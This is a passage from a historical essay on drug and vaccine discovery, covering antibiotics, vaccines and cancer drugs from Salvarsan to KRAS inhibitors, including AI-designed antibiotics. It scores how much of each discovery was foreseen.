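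The method favoured bacteria that grow quickly in the laboratory and constantly produce large amounts of an antibiotic. Many of these bacteria make the same few compounds, so researchers kept rediscovering them. Each new antibiotic also made the next harder to find, because it added another known compound to rule out. Companies found few new marketable compounds this way after the 1960s. According to *Platforms for Antibiotic Discovery* (Lewis, 2013), nearly all the antibiotics in use were discovered between the 1940s and the 1960s or derived from drugs discovered then.

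The soil had not run out of antibiotics. Mao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research*, report an estimate that more than 99% of microbial species do not grow under standard laboratory conditions. The genome of one familiar *Streptomyces* species suggests that it can produce over 20 antibiotics, but researchers had detected only three in laboratory cultures. Terekhov and colleagues describe a device that grows bacteria behind a membrane in contact with the soil they came from. It led to the discovery of a new antibiotic, teixobactin, which suggests that the method of growing bacteria had been the main limit on discovery.

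LEO Pharma's chemists spent about 5% of their time between 1946 and 1959 looking for new natural antibiotics and found none they could sell. In 1960, the company discovered fusidic acid by chance while working on modified penicillins. Leisner argues that LEO could make use of the discovery because it already had experience in growing microbes and purifying what they produced.

### A foreseen route that failed

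In 1995 scientists published the first complete genome of a bacterium, and drug companies saw a more rational way to find antibiotics. They could choose a protein that bacteria need to survive, then use robots to test huge collections of synthetic chemicals for one that blocked it. This approach is called target-based discovery.

GlaxoSmithKline made one of the largest attempts. Payne, Gwynn and colleagues (2007), in *Drugs for bad bugs*, report that the company evaluated more than 300 genes and ran 70 screening campaigns over seven years. According to a National Academies workshop report, only 16 campaigns produced hits (compounds with the desired effect in the screen) and five produced leads (compounds good enough to develop further).

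That is a success rate of 7%. In slides from a talk, Vallance (2014), then GlaxoSmithKline's head of research, compared it with an industry average of 80% across all types of disease. He also reported that Pfizer had obtained four leads from 62 screens, or 6.5%, so GlaxoSmithKline had not simply been unlucky. Drug research was becoming less productive in general, but the gap between 7% and 80% suggests a problem specific to antibiotics. At the workshop, Karen Shaw, an executive at Cubist Pharmaceuticals, said genomics had revealed no new targets that led to new drugs.

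The companies had no shortage of targets. Pompliano (2007), in *Antibacterial discovery*, a talk subtitled "It's not about the target", said that the difficulty was finding suitable chemicals to act on them. Terekhov and colleagues give three reasons:

- Synthetic chemicals are bad at getting into bacteria, especially Gram-negative bacteria, which have an extra outer membrane.
- Companies had chosen their chemical collections to suit drugs that act on human cells, and antibiotics tend to have different physical properties.
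- The collections covered only a small part of the range of possible molecules.

A chemical could therefore block a purified protein in a test tube but leave the living bacterium unharmed. Waksman's method avoided this problem because a substance usually had to get into the test microbe to produce a clear zone. The substances had also evolved to work against other microbes. His approach was phenotypic screening, in which researchers look for a useful effect in cells or animals without first choosing a molecular target.

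In these campaigns, informed experts had specified both the goal and the method, but the method did not work. Lists of successful discoveries leave out such cases, so they can make planned research look more reliable than it was.

### Halicin

In 2020 James Collins and colleagues at MIT published the discovery of halicin, an antibacterial compound they found with a neural network. They trained the network on measurements of how well 2,335 compounds stopped the gut bacterium *E. coli* from growing, according to *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining*. The network learned which chemical structures tended to work, and the researchers used it to rank compounds in other collections, then tested the most promising ones in the laboratory.

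Halicin was already known as a possible diabetes drug. It kills many kinds of bacteria and looks quite different from existing antibiotics. Akhila Kosaraju described halicin's antibacterial properties as unexpected in an article published by GARDP (2026), a non-profit antibiotic developer. Kosaraju runs Phare Bio, which works with Collins's laboratory.

The molecule was somewhat familiar, however. *Deep learning and generative methods in cheminformatics and chemical biology* points out that halicin, like the existing antibiotics nitrofurantoin and metronidazole, has a nitro group attached to a ring of five atoms. A chemist asked about halicin might have thought it worth testing, but nobody had a particular reason to ask.

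### Designing NG1 and DN1

Halicin was on a list of existing chemicals. The largest computer libraries contain about 10¹¹ compounds, while one estimate of the number of possible drug-like molecules is 10⁶⁰. In *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design* (2025), Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues therefore tried to design antibiotics that were not in any library. They used neural networks trained on laboratory tests of about 39,000 compounds against both the bacterium that causes gonorrhoea and *Staphylococcus aureus*.

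For gonorrhoea, the team first scored more than 45 million chemical fragments. They removed those likely to be toxic or too similar to known antibiotics, then tested 66 existing compounds that contained some of the remaining fragments. Seven compounds stopped the bacteria from growing, and two of these shared a fragment the team called F1.

Two programs then built larger molecules around F1. One repeatedly added, removed or swapped atoms and chemical groups, keeping the versions with the best predicted activity. The other, a variational autoencoder, had learned from about 1.7 million known compounds how to convert a molecule into a set of numbers and back. The researchers could vary these numbers to generate new structures.

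For *S. aureus*, they also let the programs work without a starting fragment. The two searches led to NG1 and DN1 respectively:

| Stage | Search that led to NG1 | Search that led to DN1 |
|---|---|---|
| Structures proposed | About 7.5 million | About 29 million |
| Left after computer filtering | 963 | 4,831 |
| Shortlisted | 80 | 90 |
| Made | 2, out of 27 attempted | 22 |
| Active against the bacteria | 1 | 6 |

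Overall, the programs proposed more than 36 million structures, and seven of the 24 compounds made (29%) were active. These totals omit a less successful search based on a different fragment, which produced about 22 million more structures and 16 more compounds, only one of which had even a weak effect. Including that search lowers the success rate to eight out of 40, or 20%.

That is still a good rate for new types of molecule, but most of the compounds that the networks scored highly did not work. Collins told Fierce Biotech that the main obstacle was whether chemists could make the molecules, not computing power. The team also relied on human judgement, going through the 4,831 candidates by hand to choose the 90 for *S. aureus*.

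In mice with gonorrhoea, NG1 reduced the number of bacteria about a thousandfold compared with an inactive treatment. It appears to act on LptA, a protein that helps build the bacterium's outer membrane. Scientists had proposed LptA as a target, but no existing drug acted on it. Krishnan and colleagues identified LptA as NG1's target only after they had the molecule, whereas GlaxoSmithKline had started with targets and then looked for molecules.

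DN1 damages bacterial membranes more broadly. In mice with a drug-resistant skin infection, it reduced the bacteria about tenfold. MIT News' *Using generative AI, researchers design compounds that can kill drug-resistant bacteria* overstates this by saying that DN1 cleared the infection. Fusidic acid, which LEO discovered by accident, worked about as well in the same experiment.

Neither compound is yet a medicine. In August 2025 Phare Bio was modifying both so they could be tested further, and a year later the Antibiotics-AI Project at MIT still listed only animal results for them. Kosaraju's article puts the odds of an initial compound becoming an approved drug at one or two in 10,000, rising to about one in ten for those that enter human trials. NG1 and DN1 are between these stages. In December 2025 Phare Bio also announced a partnership with the company Basilea to develop an antibiotic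 against Gram-negative bacteria, starting from a description of what patients need.

### Scoring the antibiotics

| Drug | Foreseen goal | Foreseen route | Recognisable in advance | Foreseen use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvarsan | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prontosil | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Penicillin | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Streptomycin | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amoxicillin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
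| Halicin | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not yet in use |
| NG1 and DN1 | Yes | Yes | No | Not yet in use |

Penicillin's goal and use are both rated "partly" foreseen. The goal gets this rating because Fleming had long wanted something that killed bacteria but spared white blood cells, although he was not looking for it on the plate where the mould grew. The use gets it because he suggested penicillin as an antiseptic but did not develop it as a treatment for infections throughout the body. In 1928 many bacteriologists doubted that any chemical could cure such infections. They had changed their minds after the success of the sulfa drugs by the time Florey and Chain began work, so experts in 1939 would have found penicillin much more plausible.

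Streptomycin, like Salvarsan, gets a "no" on the third question because nothing distinguished it from the other candidates beforehand. Amoxicillin, a derivative of penicillin, is the only clear "yes".

NG1 and DN1 get a "no" partly because Krishnan and colleagues rejected candidates that were too similar to any of 559 known antibacterial compounds. This removed the molecules that experts would have recognised most easily.

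## Vaccines: planned programmes that depended on unplanned steps

A vaccine resembles a disease-causing microbe closely enough to train the immune system, but not so closely that it causes the disease. Developers nearly always start with a disease they want to prevent, so the goal is foreseen, but the way to reach it has been much harder to predict.

### Pasteur's chicken cholera vaccine

In the usual story, Louis Pasteur left cultures of the chicken cholera microbe in his Paris laboratory over the summer of 1879. When he came back, the old cultures made hens ill but did not kill them. He then injected the same hens with a fresh, deadly culture, and they survived. The vaccine alliance Gavi still describes the discovery as an accident in *Scrutiny or public spectacle?*

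In *Pasteur et le choléra des poules*, Cadeddu (1985) compared this story with Pasteur's notebooks, which Pasteur's family had kept private for decades. Cadeddu traced the story to a book that Pasteur's colleague Émile Duclaux published in 1896, the year after Pasteur died. Later biographers repeated the story.

According to a note Pasteur wrote in March 1880, he had written from his holiday home to ask his assistant Émile Roux to restart four cultures set aside in July. The new cultures grew slowly. Roux thought the microbe had stopped growing and injected two hens with the July culture, and both survived. Eight days later he injected them again with one of the new cultures, and both died within four days. In the famous story, the hens survive the second injection. *Louis Pasteur* (Cavaillon and Legout, 2022) concludes that the episode in that story never happened.

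Pasteur arrived at the vaccine over the following months, with many reversals. On 20 December 1879 he noticed that he had mistakenly grown the microbe in broth that had turned acidic in the air. Ten days later he dismissed the idea of vaccinating with old cultures as an illusion. In early January 1880 all 12 hens injected with an older culture were alive, compared with 4 of 12 given a more recent one, and three of those four soon died. By 23 January he was convinced that the first injection had to make a hen fairly ill to protect it. He announced the vaccine that winter but withheld the method, and in August he told the surgeon Joseph Lister that he did not yet understand it well enough. In October 1880 he first suggested that oxygen weakened the microbe.

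Cadeddu goes too far in concluding that chance played no part. The acidic broth was a mistake, and Cadeddu concedes that the March note does not completely rule out an accident. He suspects that Roux was testing acidic cultures on his own initiative, but admits he has no direct proof.

Pasteur was aiming for a vaccine. He knew that Edward Jenner had used cowpox, a mild disease, to protect people from smallpox. The French doctor Auzias-Turenne had already written that the agents of disease could weaken and regain their strength. An expert in 1879 could therefore have proposed using a weakened microbe as a vaccine, but could not have said how to make one.

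### Polio and the leftover flasks

Polio vaccination was one of the most clearly directed programmes in medical history. President Franklin Roosevelt, who had caught polio in 1921, set up the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938. Its public appeal, the March of Dimes, raised nearly $19 million in 1945 alone.

The main obstacle was the supply of virus, which researchers had to extract from infected monkeys. Most believed that it grew only in nervous tissue, which was hard to keep alive in a laboratory. In 1936 Albert Sabin and Peter Olitsky grew it in human embryonic brain tissue but failed with other tissues, probably because years of passage through monkeys' brains had adapted their strain to nerve cells.

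The Foundation also paid for more general research. The Harvard Crimson reported in *Polio Fund Allots $204,000 Gift to Med School Labs* that the Foundation gave Harvard Medical School a five-year grant in 1946 to study viruses of all kinds, with particular attention to polio "at some point". According to *Polio* (Emrich and Richter, 2021), a Foundation grant for basic virus research partly funded the laboratory John Enders opened at Boston Children's Hospital in 1947. None of the laboratory's first projects was on polio. Enders was studying mumps, Thomas Weller wanted to grow the chickenpox virus, and Frederick Robbins was looking for a virus that caused diarrhoea in infants.

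Weller began with mumps. Earlier researchers had usually moved material to a new culture every three or four days, but Weller kept the same tissue and replaced the fluid around it, which gave a slow-growing virus a month or more to multiply.

In March 1948 Weller tried the method on chickenpox, using human embryonic skin and muscle. He added polio virus from the laboratory's refrigerator to four leftover flasks, a step he later called "almost an afterthought", according to The Scientist. Weller and Robbins (1991), in *John Franklin Enders*, recall that after 20 days the fluid from these cultures paralysed every mouse they injected. It is not clear who had the idea. Emrich and Richter, in an article published by the immunologists' association AAI, credit Enders, but the association's biography of Weller, *Thomas H. Weller, M.D*, credits Weller.

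In their Nobel lecture, *The cultivation of the poliomyelitis viruses in tissue culture* (1954), Enders, Robbins and Weller said that they had had "no immediate intention" of working on polio. But they had discussed the growing evidence that the virus could multiply outside the nervous system. Patients' faeces contained enormous amounts of it, and the researchers found it hard to believe that nerve cells had produced it all. They had spare flasks of tissue culture by luck, but they already had a reason to expect that the virus might grow in them.

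Enders and colleagues then found that the virus visibly damaged the cells it grew in. This let researchers detect the virus, measure it and test for antibodies without injecting monkeys. The group thought that without this second discovery, their method would have been useful mainly for producing virus.

They published the first results in January 1949, and Jonas Salk asked for a sample that autumn. His vaccine used virus grown in culture and then killed with formaldehyde. In 1954, 440,000 schoolchildren received the vaccine in a trial, and The Harvard Crimson reported the following April that it was 80 to 90 percent successful.

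Supporters of both planned and free research can cite this history. The Foundation had a goal and paid for the work, but nobody had planned the crucial experiment. Even without the spare flasks, someone would probably have tried it within a few years, because other virologists had access to the evidence that had persuaded Enders.

### Hepatitis B: a protein with no known connection to the disease

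Doctors had known since the Second World War that blood transfusions could transmit a form of hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver. Virologists spent years looking for the cause but could not grow the virus. Baruch Blumberg, an American geneticist and physician, found it while working on something else.

Blumberg was studying how blood proteins vary between populations. He used blood from patients who had received many transfusions, since their immune systems would have made antibodies against donor proteins that their own blood lacked. In 1963 an antibody from a haemophilia patient in New York reacted with a blood sample from an Aboriginal Australian. Blumberg and his colleagues named the unknown protein the Australia antigen.

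Baruch Blumberg's team at first thought the Australia antigen, a protein they had found in blood, might be an inherited trait connected with leukaemia, because it was common in leukaemia patients. They therefore tested people with Down's syndrome, who have a high risk of leukaemia, and often found it in them too. In 1966 a man with Down's syndrome who had previously tested negative became positive, although an inherited protein should not appear for the first time in an adult. Further tests showed that he had developed hepatitis, and other researchers soon confirmed the link between the antigen and the disease. The antigen turned out to be the outer protein of the hepatitis B virus.

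The rest was mostly planned. Carriers' blood contains large numbers of empty particles made of this protein, which cannot cause an infection. In 1969 Blumberg and Irving Millman applied for a patent on a vaccine made by purifying these particles. Merck developed such a vaccine, and US regulators approved it in 1981. Five years later they approved a version made in yeast, which did not require human blood.

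Blumberg said in his 1976 Nobel lecture that he could not have planned the investigation from the start as a search for the cause of hepatitis B. This seems right, since even his first theory about the antigen was wrong.

### RSV: designing a protein that keeps its shape

Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) causes lung infections that are most dangerous to infants and old people. In the 1960s researchers made a vaccine by killing the virus with formaldehyde, a method that had worked for polio. The vaccine made the disease worse. In one trial, 16 of the 20 vaccinated infants who later caught RSV needed hospital treatment, and two died. Only one of the 21 infected infants in the comparison group needed hospital treatment.

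This failure held back RSV vaccines for decades, and the shape of one protein turned out to explain much of it. RSV's F protein permanently changes shape as it fuses the virus with a human cell. The immune system's most powerful antibodies recognise the protein's earlier, "prefusion" shape. But that shape is unstable, so vaccines often presented the wrong one.

In 2013 Jason McLellan, Barney Graham, Peter Kwong and their colleagues at the NIH determined the prefusion structure by using an antibody to hold the F protein in that shape. They then added a chemical bond between two parts of the protein and filled gaps inside it so that it would keep this shape by itself. Animals vaccinated with the altered protein made far more protective antibodies. In May 2023 US regulators approved two vaccines based on prefusion F, one from GSK and one from Pfizer.

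The researchers wanted an RSV vaccine, identified the structural problem and solved it by design. But McLellan had joined the NIH to work on HIV, and he took up RSV after a shortage of space put him near Graham's group.

### The parts of the mRNA vaccines

The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 give the body's cells instructions for making a viral protein. The vaccines combined several inventions, not all of which were developed for vaccines.

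Chemically modified mRNA came from research partly aimed at vaccines. Katalin Karikó wanted to use mRNA to make therapeutic proteins inside patients, and Drew Weissman wanted an HIV vaccine, but laboratory-made mRNA caused inflammation. They noticed that some natural RNA, which carries many small chemical changes, did not. In 2005 they reported that replacing uridine, one of mRNA's four building blocks, with a modified form greatly reduced the reaction. The German company CureVac later tested a COVID-19 vaccine with unmodified mRNA. It was 48% effective, about half the figure for the two successful mRNA vaccines, which used modified mRNA. CureVac's vaccine also used a lower dose and was tested against newer variants, so the modification may explain only part of the gap.

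The lipid particles that carry the mRNA came from a different field. Chemists had developed them largely to deliver short pieces of RNA that switch off genes in the liver. The first such drug, patisiran, treats a rare inherited nerve disease and was approved in 2018. Vaccines were a new use for the particles, which again had to get fragile RNA into a cell.

Researchers deliberately designed the stabilised spike protein for coronavirus vaccines. Graham, McLellan and others applied what they had learned from RSV to MERS, a coronavirus that had emerged in 2012. By 2017 they had shown that two small substitutions held its spike in the prefusion shape.

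The last step was very fast because the others were already complete. Scientists released the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. By 13 January, the NIH and the company Moderna had settled on a vaccine sequence that had the same two substitutions at the matching positions. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, and by the end of the year large trials had shown that the Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech vaccines were about 95% effective. An expert could have described the whole route in January 2020 but could hardly have done so in 2000.

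### Four decades without an HIV vaccine

In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, said she hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years. There is still no vaccine, although Yaqub (2015), in *Explaining Variation in Medical Innovation*, puts spending on HIV vaccine research at almost $1 billion a year.

Yaqub argues that neither money nor demand explains why some vaccines are so much harder to develop than others. He emphasizes two conditions: whether researchers can safely learn from tests in people, and whether they have animals in which the disease behaves similarly. He compared HIV with 33 other diseases, including these:

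| | Good animal models | No good animal models |
|---|---|---|
| Safer to test in people | H1N1 influenza, typhoid | Mumps, rubella, chickenpox |
| Dangerous to test in people | Polio, hepatitis A and B | HIV, dengue, malaria, tuberculosis |

HIV is a difficult vaccine target for two reasons. First, nobody normally clears the virus, so developers can't imitate natural recovery, which gives people some immunity to most other infections. It also means that a vaccine that accidentally infected someone could do permanent harm. Second, HIV mutates extremely fast. After six years, the variation inside a single patient can match that of a worldwide influenza outbreak.

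Chimpanzees can catch HIV but do not usually develop AIDS. Researchers therefore infect macaques with a related monkey virus, or with hybrids of the two viruses. Different laboratories have used different strains and species, which makes their results hard to compare. *Vaccine innovation, translational research and the management of knowledge accumulation* (Yaqub and Nightingale, 2012) uses polio to show how much coordination a programme may need when it lacks good animal models.

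The two oldest ways to make a vaccine, weakening the virus and killing it, were too dangerous for HIV. A weakened virus might regain its strength or cause AIDS decades later, and a manufacturer might fail to kill every virus in a batch. Most developers turned to vaccines containing only parts of the virus, which are safer but tend to produce a weaker immune response. AIDS drugs did not have to be as safe, because dying patients would accept severe side effects that healthy people would not accept from a vaccine.

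Yaqub calls his explanation a tentative first step, and it has limits. He classified the diseases already knowing which ones had vaccines, and a good animal model can be a result of successful research as well as a cause. Dengue and malaria now have approved vaccines despite their place in the table. But Yaqub accepts that difficulty can change, noting that polio, diphtheria and yellow fever began in the same group as HIV and that vaccines followed once researchers had better techniques and animal models.

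The large HIV trials have gone badly:

- A vaccine based on gp120, a protein on the surface of the virus, had no effect in trials that began around 1999.
- Researchers stopped another trial in 2007, after more people had caught HIV in the vaccine group than in the placebo group.
- A trial of about 16,000 people in Thailand, which cost $119 million, reported a small and temporary benefit in 2009.
- Three more large trials of other combinations failed between 2020 and 2023.

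Most HIV vaccine researchers now hope to induce broadly neutralising antibodies, which block many strains of the virus. Some infected people make them, usually after years of infection. The immune system normally targets the most conspicuous parts of the virus, which differ so much between strains that they act as decoys, as aidsmap's *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (2026) explains. One strategy uses a series of different vaccines. The first activates the rare immune cells that could eventually make broadly neutralising antibodies, and later doses guide those cells' development.

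*Experimental HIV Vaccine Shows Breakthrough Promise In Primate Study* (Pandey) reports that one HIV vaccine candidate, after 14 years of research, produced broadly neutralising antibodies in about 44% of macaques. This does not prove that it would protect people, and *Developing an HIV vaccine, one small step at a time* (de Miguel) notes that no HIV vaccine has yet shown protective efficacy in large trials. Gray (2026) expects the next efficacy trial to be at least five years away.

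Gray adds that other ways of preventing HIV now work so well that designing an ethical vaccine trial is harder. In one study of lenacapavir, a drug injected twice a year, none of the 2,134 women who received it caught HIV. Even without a vaccine, researchers have therefore come much closer to the broader goal of preventing infection.

The search for an HIV vaccine has also helped with other diseases. Weissman worked on mRNA because of it, and it brought McLellan to the NIH. Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine used the same carrier virus as two of the failed HIV vaccines. These benefits may justify much of the spending, but they do not make an HIV vaccine more likely to work.

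### Scoring the vaccines

These scores are for each vaccine as a whole, although some of its parts came from work with other aims.

| Vaccine | Foreseen goal | Foreseen route | Recognisable in advance | Foreseen use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken cholera | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Polio | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Hepatitis B | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| RSV | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
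| COVID-19 (mRNA) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| HIV | Yes | Not yet known | Not yet known | No vaccine yet |

The route to a polio vaccine counts as partly foreseen because researchers had already tried killed-virus vaccines in the 1930s but did not know how to grow enough virus safely. Experts in 1960 would have had no reason to look for a hepatitis B vaccine in a survey of inherited blood proteins, though they might have accepted the idea if told that a protein found in the survey came from the virus.

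The scores for RSV and COVID-19 apply to the years just before the vaccines were developed, and would have been lower a few decades earlier. The mRNA vaccines get a "partly" on the third question because regulators had never approved an mRNA vaccine. When the trials began, the FDA was asking for at least 50% efficacy, and few experts expected 95%.

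## Cancer drugs: mustard gas, platinum electrodes and designed inhibitors

In the first half of the twentieth century, doctors treated cancer mainly with surgery and radiation. The early cancer drugs stopped both cancerous and healthy cells from dividing. Chemists later learned to design drugs that block a particular protein a tumour depends on. Most of the important drugs involved both luck and design.

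### Nitrogen mustard and the Bari legend

During the First World War, the American army doctor Edward Krumbhaar examined the blood of gassed soldiers at a base hospital in France. His paper *Rôle of the Blood and the Bone Marrow* reported in January 1919 that mustard gas damaged the blood and bone marrow, and that this damage often affected a patient's chances. According to Hektoen International, an online journal of medical history, he and his wife Helen studied 75 patients. Their white blood cell counts rose at first, then collapsed about two weeks after exposure.

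A poison that destroys white blood cells might also destroy cancers that arise from them, but more than twenty years passed before anyone acted on this idea. In the meantime, Isaac Berenblum, a pathologist in Leeds, applied mustard gas to mice because he expected the irritation to make their tumours grow faster. In 1929 he reported that it had slowed their growth. HistoryNet's *Debunking the legend that chemotherapy came from a WWII tragedy* recounts that doctors at Memorial Hospital in New York then treated 13 skin cancer patients with a diluted solution of the gas. They reported success in 1931 but took the work no further.

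In early 1942 the US government gave Yale University a secret contract to study chemical weapons. According to Invention & Technology's *From Poison Gas To Wonder Drug*, two Yale pharmacologists, Louis Goodman and Alfred Gilman, were assigned to find protection against, or antidotes to, nitrogen mustards, newer relatives of mustard gas. They noticed that one of these compounds killed white blood cells and lymph cells in rabbits, and thought it might kill tumour cells too. A colleague gave them one mouse with a large lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. After two doses the tumour softened and shrank, but it grew back. Schiff notes in *Pioneers in chemotherapy* that a second treatment worked less well and a third did nothing.

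The first patient, known only as J.D., was a 47-year-old factory worker with a lymphoma so large that he could not move his head. He received his first injection on 27 August 1942. Within days he could eat and sleep more easily, and a month later his doctors could find no trace of the cancer. It returned in October, and he died on 1 December. His treatment had followed almost exactly the same course as the mouse's. Doctors at Yale found his lost chart in 2010. The published account of his case, written from memory in 1946, contained many errors, according to Yale New Haven Health's *Newly found records detail birth of chemotherapy at Yale* (2011).

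J.D. received his first dose 15 months before the Bari disaster, which textbooks, a 2003 World Health Organization monograph and many popular histories mistakenly treat as the origin of chemotherapy. On 2 December 1943, German bombers attacked the Italian port and sank an American ship with a secret cargo of 2,000 mustard gas bombs. More than 600 military personnel needed hospital treatment for the gas, and 83 of them died within a month. Stewart Alexander, an army doctor who investigated, saw from the autopsies that the gas had stopped certain cells from dividing, and suggested that something similar might stop cancer. His findings helped to interest other doctors in chemotherapy after the war. HistoryNet attributes the mistake about its origin partly to wartime secrecy, since the army did not release the Yale results until 1946.

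Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues, whose count attributed 35.2% of cancer drugs to chance, also credit Alexander with the "breakthrough observation" that nitrogen mustard depletes white blood cells. Krumbhaar had reported the same effect of mustard gas 24 years before Bari. It is still right to count the drug as partly accidental, because the Yale project was looking for antidotes. But Goodman and Gilman had a good reason to try the compound on a tumour, so its history resembles that of imipramine or penicillin, in which an unexpected observation led to a planned test. Chemists later modified the molecule to make other cancer drugs, including cyclophosphamide and chlorambucil.

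### Cisplatin

In the 1960s Barnett Rosenberg, a biophysicist at Michigan State University, noticed that pictures of dividing cells look much like iron filings around a magnet, and wondered whether an electric field could affect cell division. *From Cancer Patient to Provider* describes how he tested this by passing a current through a solution of *E. coli*. He chose platinum electrodes because scientists thought platinum had no biological effects.

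When the current was on, the bacteria stopped dividing but kept growing, into filaments up to 300 times their normal length. The electric field seemed to be responsible. To check, Rosenberg's colleague T. Krigas tested the chemicals in the solution one by one, according to *The Role of Tumour Metabolism in Cisplatin Resistance*. A little platinum from the electrodes, which were thought to be inert, had dissolved and reacted with ammonium chloride in the solution.

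Identifying the right compound took longer. *Metallodrugs* explains that the group first blamed a platinum salt, but light had been changing the salt into another compound, which stopped the bacteria from dividing. The researchers then made related compounds and found a more active one, cisplatin, a flat molecule with two chlorine atoms on the same side of the platinum. The Italian chemist Michele Peyrone had made it in the 1840s, and nobody had found a medical use for it in more than a century.

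Rosenberg had published the bacterial results in 1965. Cancer cells divide uncontrollably, so it made sense to test a chemical that blocked division without stopping growth. This was not a strong prediction, since many substances that stop bacteria do nothing to tumours, but the experiment was cheap. In 1969 the group reported that cisplatin worked against a sarcoma and a leukaemia in mice. *Cisplatin in Liver Cancer Therapy* dates the first clinical trials to 1971. The drug worked especially well against testicular and ovarian cancer, although it could damage the kidneys, nerves and hearing. US regulators approved it in 1978.

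Planned searches for cancer drugs also produced surprises. The United States set up a national screening centre in 1955, and it tested more than 11,000 compounds in its first five years. *Historical Perspective and Current Trends in Anticancer Drug Development* describes a compound that the Allied Chemical Company had made as an ink and submitted for routine testing, which was unexpectedly active against cancer. Chemists made 47 variants without improving it, then borrowed features from an existing cancer drug, doxorubicin, and obtained mitoxantrone, which was ten times as active.

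Screening programmes are meant to find unexpected activity, though *Historical Perspective* calls this discovery accidental. The same tests would probably have detected cisplatin's activity if someone had submitted the compound, but people who thought platinum had no biological effects had little reason to do so.

### Imatinib, the standard example of design

Imatinib, sold as Gleevec or Glivec, treats chronic myeloid leukaemia (CML), a cancer of the blood-forming cells. Scientists had spent decades working out its cause. *Proof of Concept to Clinical Confirmation* gives the main dates:

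- In 1960 Peter Nowell and David Hungerford found an unusually short chromosome in CML cells, later known as the Philadelphia chromosome.
- In 1973 Janet Rowley showed that it forms when chromosomes 9 and 22 exchange pieces.
- In 1982 researchers found that the exchange joins two genes into one, called BCR-ABL.
- In 1990 they showed that this gene causes the disease in mice.

The gene produces an overactive tyrosine kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins. In CML this signals the cell to keep dividing. A drug that blocked the enzyme should therefore treat the disease, but many scientists doubted that anyone could make one. All kinases take their phosphate from the same molecule, ATP, which binds in a similar pocket on each enzyme. *Does the pursuit of scientific excellence serve or hamper translational medical research* notes that researchers widely assumed a drug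 aimed at this pocket would block many kinases and be too toxic. The Swiss company Ciba-Geigy, now part of Novartis, was among the first to try to develop such a drug.

Its chemists found their starting compound while looking for something to block a different kinase, protein kinase C. They then changed the molecule piece by piece, as *Past, present, and future of Bcr-Abl inhibitors* describes:

1. A ring containing nitrogen made the compound more active in cells.
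2. An amide group let it block tyrosine kinases.
3. Changes to another ring removed its effect on protein kinase C and made it more selective for BCR-ABL.
4. A further group helped it dissolve in water, so that patients could take it by mouth.
5. A spacer prevented the new group from creating a structure that might cause mutations.

The team tested hundreds of compounds. The oncologist Brian Druker, who thought CML was the ideal disease for testing a kinase blocker, worked with them and led the first trial. The trial began in June 1998 with patients for whom interferon, the usual drug, had failed. Blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took at least 300 mg a day. In seven of the 54, doctors could no longer detect the Philadelphia chromosome. US regulators approved the drug in May 2001.

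Even with imatinib, a designed drug, chemists achieved selectivity by trial and error. *Four Decades of Molecular Innovation in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia* explains that imatinib fits the ABL enzyme only when the enzyme is in an inactive shape that few other kinases share. This is largely why the drug is selective, but researchers learned it from structural studies after they had developed the compound.

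Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues nevertheless list imatinib among the drugs that turned out to help with a condition their makers did not have in mind. They do not say why, but they may have been thinking of the starting compound, which came from work on a different kinase. This was only modest luck, because kinases resemble each other and chemists could reasonably hope to adapt a compound from one to another, as they deliberately did.

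The other possible reason is a later use that imatinib's developers had not set out to find, against gastrointestinal stromal tumours, a rare cancer of the digestive tract. Imatinib also blocks KIT, a kinase that drives most of these tumours. In 1998 Japanese researchers reported mutations that kept KIT permanently active in the tumours, and in 2000 doctors in Finland tried imatinib on a patient, whose tumours shrank. US regulators approved this use in 2002. It is fair to call this use unplanned but not accidental, because the doctors knew what the drug blocked and why that should help. For CML, imatinib deserves its reputation as a designed drug.

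### KRAS: a target that experts had given up on

The KRAS protein is a switch for cell growth. It is on when bound to a small molecule called GTP and off when bound to a similar one, GDP. Mutations that keep it on are among the most common in human cancer, so researchers wanted a drug against it for decades. But many came to call KRAS "undruggable", because it binds GTP so tightly that a drug can hardly compete, and the rest of its surface seemed too smooth for a drug to attach to.

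Ostrem, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *K-Ras(G12C) inhibitors allosterically control GTP affinity and effector interactions*, made use of G12C, a mutation common in lung cancer. It gives K-Ras a cysteine, an amino acid that contains sulphur, at a position where the normal protein has none. The team tested 480 small compounds that could bond with this sulphur, then weighed the protein to see which had stuck. About nine compounds (1.9%) passed the threshold.

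X-ray images showed a modified version of the best compound in a pocket that was not visible in earlier structures of the protein. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that the pocket was hidden because it opens only when a compound binds there. Ostrem and colleagues made nearly 100 related compounds that attached permanently to KRAS and held it in its off state. The one they tested in lung cancer cells killed cells with the mutation more readily than cells without it.

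The plan to attack the cysteine was deliberate and made chemical sense. The pocket was a surprise, though not a complete one, because some earlier structures had shown a groove there and other researchers had suggested that a drug might bind nearby. Once researchers knew its shape, companies could design better drugs. US regulators approved sotorasib for lung cancers with the G12C mutation in 2021 and adagrasib in 2022.

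Most pancreatic cancers have other RAS mutations, which do not provide the useful cysteine. Daraxonrasib works without it. Inside the cell, the drug first binds to another protein, cyclophilin A, and the two together attach to RAS and block its signals. Experts had a precedent in the transplant drug cyclosporin, which had long been known to block a different protein by joining with cyclophilin.

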